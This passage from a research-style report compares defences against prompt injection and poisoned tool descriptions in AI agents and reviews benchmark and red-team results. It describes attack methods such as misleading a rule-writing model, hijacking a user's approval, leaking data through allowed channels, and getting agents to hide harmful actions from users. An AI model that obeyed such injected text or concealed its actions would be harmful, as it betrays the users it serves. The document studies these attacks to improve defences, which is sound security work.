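Progent's rule-writing model also reads the list of tools. If a poisoned description leads it to allow a harmful call in the first policy, the solver will not detect the mistake, because it only compares later policies with earlier ones. Progent optionally lets a person review the first policy, which could catch the mistake. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Progent and four other defences against poisoned descriptions, some written to mislead the rule-writing model. All five gave only partial protection.

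Their own defence, Tool-Guard, separates tools during planning. It checks whether each proposed call fits the user's request and whether its inputs come from that request or earlier results. If a call to a payment tool fails the check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list and plans again, once with each list. A poisoned weather tool on the original list can then not influence how the agent uses the payment tool. But all tools start on the same list, so Tool-Guard separates them only if the check flags a suspicious call.

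Instruction-hierarchy training also depends on trustworthy tool descriptions. In the original scheme, as Guo and colleagues describe it, tool definitions belong to the system message, which has the highest priority, while tool results have the lowest. A model that followed this ranking perfectly would give a poisoned description more authority than the user's instructions. Microsoft advises companies to treat tool descriptions as system prompts and review changes to them just as carefully. Hosts that isolate tool results therefore still need to review and pin tool descriptions.

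### The Rule of Two and withdrawing permissions

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, limits what an agent can combine. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should run only under supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful changes, such as deleting records. It is easy to apply because developers can check an agent's tools and data sources without predicting the model's behaviour. An outside server's unreviewed tool descriptions should also count as untrustworthy input.

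The main objection is that many useful agents need all three properties. For example, a mail assistant needs them to read strangers' messages, search the mailbox and send replies. Developers can split the work between sessions, but text copied from one session to another may contain an injected instruction. An agent with only two of the properties can also do harm. One that reads public comments and posts replies, with no access to private data, could still publish a stranger's spam under the company's name.

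An agent can instead start with all its tools and lose the dangerous ones when it reads something untrusted, much as in the rule David C quoted. Dongol (2026) proved a guarantee for this approach in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, with software checking each step of the proof.

The proof compares a real agent with an ideal one that is identical except that its model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing more from it than from the ideal one. This holds if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call. The proof applies to agents with a fixed plan and assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call, that the times when the model obeys untrusted text are set in advance, and that the attacker cannot time the agent's actions. It does not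 cover tool poisoning.

If an agent loses its sending tool only after reading a hostile email and then a secret, the model can send the secret before the restriction applies. Dongol's definition does not count the usefulness an agent loses with its tools, because the ideal agent has the same restriction. A system that blocks every call is therefore perfectly secure under this definition.

### Sandboxes and network restrictions

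If a sandbox limits a coding agent to one project folder, an injected instruction cannot make the agent read the user's private keys elsewhere on the machine. The sandbox blocks the attempt whatever its cause, so it works equally well against poisoned tool descriptions, malicious tool results and the model's own mistakes. It can also confine malicious code in a local server.

Restricting outgoing connections can stop a misled agent from sending data to an unknown address. A host might let a coding agent contact only its code repository and package registry. The restriction has to apply to every program the agent can run.

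Restricting an agent's connections does not stop data from leaving through the ones it needs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, the private data left through GitHub, which any useful allowlist for that agent would have included. Tighter restrictions also block legitimate work. A research agent limited to twenty approved sites is safer, but it cannot follow a reference to any other site.

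Sandboxes suit tasks with predictable needs, such as testing code in one repository. For an assistant that handles email and documents, most of the risk comes from actions the sandbox has to allow, so the host also needs rules about who may receive which data.

### Human approval

A person can judge things that a fixed rule cannot, such as whether an unusual payment makes sense. Microsoft recommends human approval for high-impact actions, including accessing financial data, sharing outside the company and changing accounts. It argues that narrow permissions are not enough if an agent can use them with too much autonomy.

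The protection that user approval gives depends heavily on what the user approves. Dongol gives the example of a system that allows one call to the sending tool after the user approves a reply. If the model obeys a hostile email before the reply goes out, it can use that approval to send private data instead. The system then blocks the real reply because the approval has been used. Tying the approval to the exact recipient and text prevents this substitution.

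Approval also fails if people stop reading the requests. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue" and of attackers who manipulate the person approving. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge the same problem with CaMeL, which also needs someone to write and maintain its policies. Willison notes that careful people make mistakes too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

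Good policies reduce approval requests by handling routine cases automatically. CaMeL can send mail to trusted addresses without user approval, and Progent prompts the user only when the agent needs new permissions. The remaining requests are unusual and harder to judge. A user who sees an unfamiliar address for Priya may have no way to check it except by opening the email it came from.

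## How injection defences are tested, and how they hold up

PIGuard is a classifier that screens tool results for injected instructions. Attacks on agents that use it succeed 0%, 28% or 71% of the time, depending on the test. All three results can be correct because the tests used different attackers, models and measurements, so a success rate is hard to interpret without those details.

### What a sound test has to specify

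Testers first have to specify what the attacker can see and know, and how many attempts the attacker may make. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: the attacker can inspect the model's internal workings, see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or see only the output itself. A stranger who emails a mail assistant can see at most the output. But the stranger may know which defence the assistant uses, and can practise on a private copy if the software is public. Security researchers therefore usually assume that the attacker knows the design.

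The definition of a successful attack can change a test's result. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) separate three stages of an attack on a web agent: the agent arrives at the attacker's page, interacts with it, and completes the harmful action, such as submitting a password. An agent that stops after the first stage has resisted the attack if success requires the harmful action, but not if arriving at the page is enough.

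A test also needs a way to check the outcome. A short program can check whether money left an account, but a person or a language model usually has to judge questions such as whether the agent's reply concealed the attack. Injected text can mislead a language model used as a judge.

A defence can reduce the attack success rate to 0% by blocking everything, so a test also has to measure how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. The test must also include harmless text that resembles an attack, to reveal false alarms. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that asks the visitor to log in first. Without such text, a filter that deletes every instruction will appear not to interfere with the user's tasks.

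Finally, a test needs enough cases and repeated trials. If an agent resists attacks in all 100 scenarios of a test, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Even a large test cannot prove that no attack would work, which is why Nasr and colleagues want researchers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences.

### AgentDojo and the trouble with fixed attacks

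The most widely used test of this kind is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gave 629 security cases. By 2026 there were over 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

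In each case the agent works through the task with real tool calls to simulated applications, and one of the results contains the attack. Ordinary code then inspects the state of the applications. Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
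- The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

In 2024, every model tested completed less than 66% of the tasks when there was no attack. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% when a detector screened the tool results. Weaker models were often harder to attack, partly because they could not carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried.

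Debenedetti and colleagues warned against treating their attacks as a permanent test, because it is easy to build a defence against one particular attack. They wanted other researchers to add new attacks designed to get past each defence. Many researchers instead reported results against the attacks that came with the software.

Tests that use fixed attack texts no longer reveal much about leading models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that these tests became saturated in mid-2025. Ma and colleagues, who built the AutoDojo benchmark, found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence would look excellent on that model. The same attack succeeded 58.6% of the time against the older GPT-4o-mini.

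AgentDojo's tasks can also make a defence look better than it is. Li and colleagues counted only six tasks, out of 97, that require the agent to change its plan after reading something. The environments contain few harmless instructions from third parties. A system that fixes its plan in advance or ignores all outside instructions therefore loses little usefulness in AgentDojo, though it might lose more in an ordinary mailbox.

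### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each of twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They used automated methods that revise an attack based on its results, and ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

| Defence | Approach | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Above 95% |
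| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
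| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text disrupts a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate. Later papers sometimes say that twelve prompt injection defences were broken more than 90% of the time, which slightly overstates the result. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The attack success rate against PIGuard was below 90%. The figure for Data Sentinel, over 80%, is the model's accuracy on another task that the attacker made it do instead.

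The rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on its original benchmark. They also gave the attacker a lot of help. For instance, the automated attacker could see how confident a classifier was that a text was malicious, which an outsider attacking a commercial product normally could not. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The results are strong evidence against relying on any of these defences alone, but they do not show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

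On a subset of scenarios and defences, the human participants collectively broke every one, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it does not mean that a typical participant did better than the program.

Web agents fared no better in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which covered 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that can also read a page's elements. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise each attack. On average, agents in both groups completed the harmful action about 92% of the time, a figure that counts only attacks that reached the last of the study's three stages. The defences were detectors, warnings in the prompt and a model that checked each proposed action. Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, none of them tracked where data came from.

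### AutoDojo: a weaker attacker and a wider range of defences

Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less. It did not know which defence the agent used, and saw only how many times each attempt succeeded. A language model revised the attack text over six rounds. They tested ten defences with five models, using 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

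| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Fixed attack success | AutoDojo attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
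| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, an old model. On the other four models, between 0.8% and 10.5% succeeded. PIGuard also removed harmless text, which reduced task completion from 66.7% to 43.9%.

The last four defences in the table, Progent, CaMeL, DRIFT and ROPE, are system-level designs, which restrict what the agent may do. DRIFT restricts the agent to a planned sequence of actions but uses a language model to judge departures from it. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive input comes from untrusted text. Across all five models, the highest success rate of adaptive attacks against any of the four was 9.0%, against DRIFT. Ma and some of the same colleagues also developed ROPE, so its results need an independent check.

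In several rows, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. Ma and colleagues required AutoDojo to produce new text, even if an existing attack worked better. A real attacker could use the better one, so Progent's relevant figure is at least 8.2%. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and give no margins of error. Progent's figures of 8.2% and 7.7% differ by about two cases out of 389, which could easily be chance, whereas PIGuard's increase is about 109 cases.

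The results also depended on how much the user's request left open. Some requests specify everything, such as a change of address with the new address included. Others tell the agent to do whatever a web page or list says. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified cases and 54.2% of open-ended ones. This is probably because filters have little to recognise when the user has asked the agent to act on outside text. The exact open-ended rate is uncertain because there were only 24 such cases, from four user tasks. But the other filters showed a similar gap, while Progent, DRIFT and ROPE did not.

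### What the stricter designs cost

CaMeL's security has drawbacks, but estimates of their size vary. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers reported that an agent running OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, against 84% without CaMeL, and that none of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent processed about 2.8 times as much input text and produced 2.7 times as much output.

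Ma and colleagues measured a much larger loss in their tests without an attack. Task completion fell from 66.7% to 26.3% with GPT-4o-mini and from 89.5% to 38.6% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The smallest fall was with GPT-5.4-mini, from 77.2% to 52.6%. Part of the difference probably comes from the models, since CaMeL depends on its planner writing a correct program. The choice of tasks may explain more of it. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office tasks. Costa and colleagues classify only 5% of those as requiring the agent to read something before it can decide what to do, compared with over 40% for banking and Slack.

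Test results also depend on preparation. CaMeL's planner needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, but AgentDojo's tool descriptions do not specify it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information before CaMeL could complete a reasonable number of tasks, and CaMeL's developers had done the same. They regard this as a small job that developers do once for each set of tools. It would be more work for a user who connects servers from many publishers.

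Costa and colleagues tested their own system, FIDES, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its policy checks were off and none when they were on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers removed these after inspection. They made some such corrections because the policy allowed the action, such as posting a Slack message that contained no link and leaked nothing. An attacker who only wanted to post such a message would have succeeded, so the zero means only that no attack broke the policy.

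The next table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over five runs.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | FIDES without policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

Some of these failures are by design, since many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES prevents if the file is untrusted. Other failures came from GPT-4o misusing the system's variables, and a better model helps with those. With OpenAI's o1, completion of the travel tasks under policy checks rose from 41% to 68%. Costa and colleagues measured their zero against one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, not against an attacker who adapts.

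Narisetty and colleagues, whose employer builds agent security tools on this kind of design, ran a small adaptive test of Progent. They used a weak open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, and repeated the whole study three times. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then tried an attack meant to persuade the model that writes Progent's rules to grant extra permissions, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

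All three averages include the office environment, where no attack succeeded even without a defence. Excluding it, attacks succeeded 38.7% of the time without a defence, 6.4% with Progent, and 4.0% with Progent when the attack was adaptive. The order stays the same, and Progent still stops most attacks. Narisetty and colleagues think that disguising the adaptive attack for the rule-writing model also made it less persuasive to the agent, so the lower rate does not mean that Progent is stronger against adaptive attackers. They tried only one such attack, and none that stayed within the actions Progent already allowed. With Progent, task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

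Losses in task completion were even larger on AgentDyn, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built to correct AgentDojo's weaknesses. Its 60 tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and all require the agent to adjust its plan and follow a helpful instruction from a third party. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn, Progent reduced task completion from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li and colleagues attribute such losses to the difficulty of writing accurate permissions for a large set of tools.

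Ma and colleagues report that CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks when Li and colleagues tested it. Ma and colleagues did not run this test themselves because CaMeL would have needed extensive new policies, so the zero may partly reflect a lack of preparation. AgentDyn is also an extreme case because all of its tasks require a change of plan, compared with only 6% of AgentDojo's. Most people's work probably falls between the two.

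### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used human attackers to compare models, whereas the tests above compare defences. The attacks came from a competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several AI companies, some of which had models among the targets. Participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and were not told the models' names. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

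Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it. In most of the 41 scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack from its user in its final reply. A program checked for the harmful action, and a language model judged the reply.

The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

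The requirement to hide the attack lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the other criteria. For Opus 4.5, just under a quarter of the attempts in which it took the harmful action met them, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of all attempts. Even if the agent's reply tells the user that it sent money to a stranger, the user may be unable to recover the money.

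Dziemian and colleagues give narrow error ranges, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use tools. These ranges probably understate the uncertainty, because a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successful attacks and people reused attacks that worked. More attempts would not necessarily show how often a different group of attackers would succeed.

The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks from the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest, so an organisation that tests its agent only with attacks collected from weaker models could badly overestimate the agent's security. Attacks did not always work again on the model they had originally succeeded against, so a single trial is a poor measure of how well an attack works.

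### Google DeepMind's automated attackers

By autumn 2026, attacks from the Gray Swan arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe human testing there as close to saturation. But the sub-1% rates come from replaying attacks that people had written against other models, and replaying stored attacks is another fixed test.

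Kurakin and colleagues built 100 new scenarios to test whether newer models had really become resistant to injection. The attacker's goal in these scenarios was usually harmless. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record some health measurements. Recognising dangerous actions doesn't help the model here, so it has to notice that the request came from a tool result rather than the user. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the tool the attacker wanted with almost exactly the intended inputs.

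The attacker was a group of 16 agents that shared notes and results, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, whereas Kurakin and colleagues report resistance, the share in which none did.

| Target model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
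|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked invulnerable until it was tested with another instance of Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker. Testing a new model against last year's attacker can therefore make it look safer than it is, much as testing it against a fixed attack can. Improvements in general ability help both attackers and defenders, and the table does not show which will gain more.

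With 100 scenarios, the true rate behind the 34% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 44%. Results also seem to vary between runs. Two of the study's tables list different success rates, 89% and 83%, for what appears to be the same pairing of Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Comparisons between companies' models need more caution. The attackers began with strategies developed against an older Gemini, and an attacker prepared on one company's models may be unusually good or bad at attacking another's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar warning about Gray Swan's Shade, an attacker trained against Claude models.

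Kurakin and colleagues switched off the classifiers and other external safeguards that surround Gemini in Google's products, so the table shows results for the models alone. In a smaller test, they left the safeguards on and had GLM-5.3 attack Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The attacker succeeded in six (7.5%) within 25 attempts. In the new scenarios, with no safeguards and 150 attempts, it succeeded against the same model about 89% of the time. Because the goals and the number of attempts also changed, the gap does not show how much the safeguards contributed.

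### Why the results do not contradict each other

A success rate below 1% on the Gray Swan attacks and a rate of 34% for Gemini 4 Argon do not describe the same event. The main tests differed in almost every respect:

| Test | Attacker | What the attacker faced | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Automated methods and over 500 people, with large resources | Twelve defences based on prompts, training or detection | Usually scenarios in which the best attack worked |
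| Ma and colleagues | Automated, six rounds, unaware of the defence | Ten defences, four of them system-level | Cases in which the final attack text worked |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 people who could see the conversation | Thirteen models | Single attempts that caused harm and usually hid it |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Sixteen cooperating agents, up to 320 attempts | Seven models, Gemini without its external safeguards | Scenarios in which any attempt caused a specific, usually harmless action |

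An attack's measured success rate can be much higher when counted by scenario instead of by attempt, as it was for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's system cards show the same effect as the number of attempts grows. The rate also depends on the attacker's goal. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was conspicuously sensitive, such as emailing a login code. A model that records unwanted health measurements might still refuse to send a password, so Kurakin and colleagues' 34% is not an estimate of data theft. However, they point out that a series of harmless actions can together cause harm.

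PIGuard's results have a similar explanation. Its 0% and 28.0% come from the same model under a fixed and an adaptive attack, respectively, and its 71% comes from an attacker who could also see the classifier's scores. But more information does not always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, AutoDojo's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. AutoDojo focused its revisions on getting past the filter, and the attacks became less persuasive to the agent.

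System-level designs did better in both AutoDojo and the Progent retest, but the attackers were weaker than those Nasr and colleagues used. Nobody in these studies gave a large team or a well-funded automated attacker full knowledge of CaMeL, FIDES or Progent and asked them to cause harm using only permitted actions. The studies therefore do not show how much enforcing rules in ordinary code would help against the strongest attackers.

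### Signing and rate limits in these tests

None of these tests included signing, pinning or a rate limit as a defence. The attacks arrived in tool results or web pages, not in tool descriptions, so the tests provide no evidence for or against signing. They also don't show how well the same models would resist an adaptive attack placed in a tool description. Jamshidi and colleagues tested a signature check, but only against fixed attacks. An adaptive test of signing would have to target its known gaps, such as stolen keys and careless reviews of updates.

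The attempt budgets give some indirect evidence of how much rate limits would help. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, the success rate was 34% with 320 attempts and 13% with 150. In the Gray Swan competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so halving the attempts would probably have roughly halved the successes.

Attackers can offset a cap on attempts by practising elsewhere, though. Kurakin and colleagues compared attackers that started with strategies from earlier practice with attackers that started with none. With 150 attempts per scenario against Gemini 3.8 Flash, practice raised the success rate of an attacker running the same model from 9% to 27%. It made almost no difference when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, whose rate went from 65% to 66%. When Argon could instead carry lessons from one scenario to the next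 during the test, its success rate rose to 95% with the same number of attempts.
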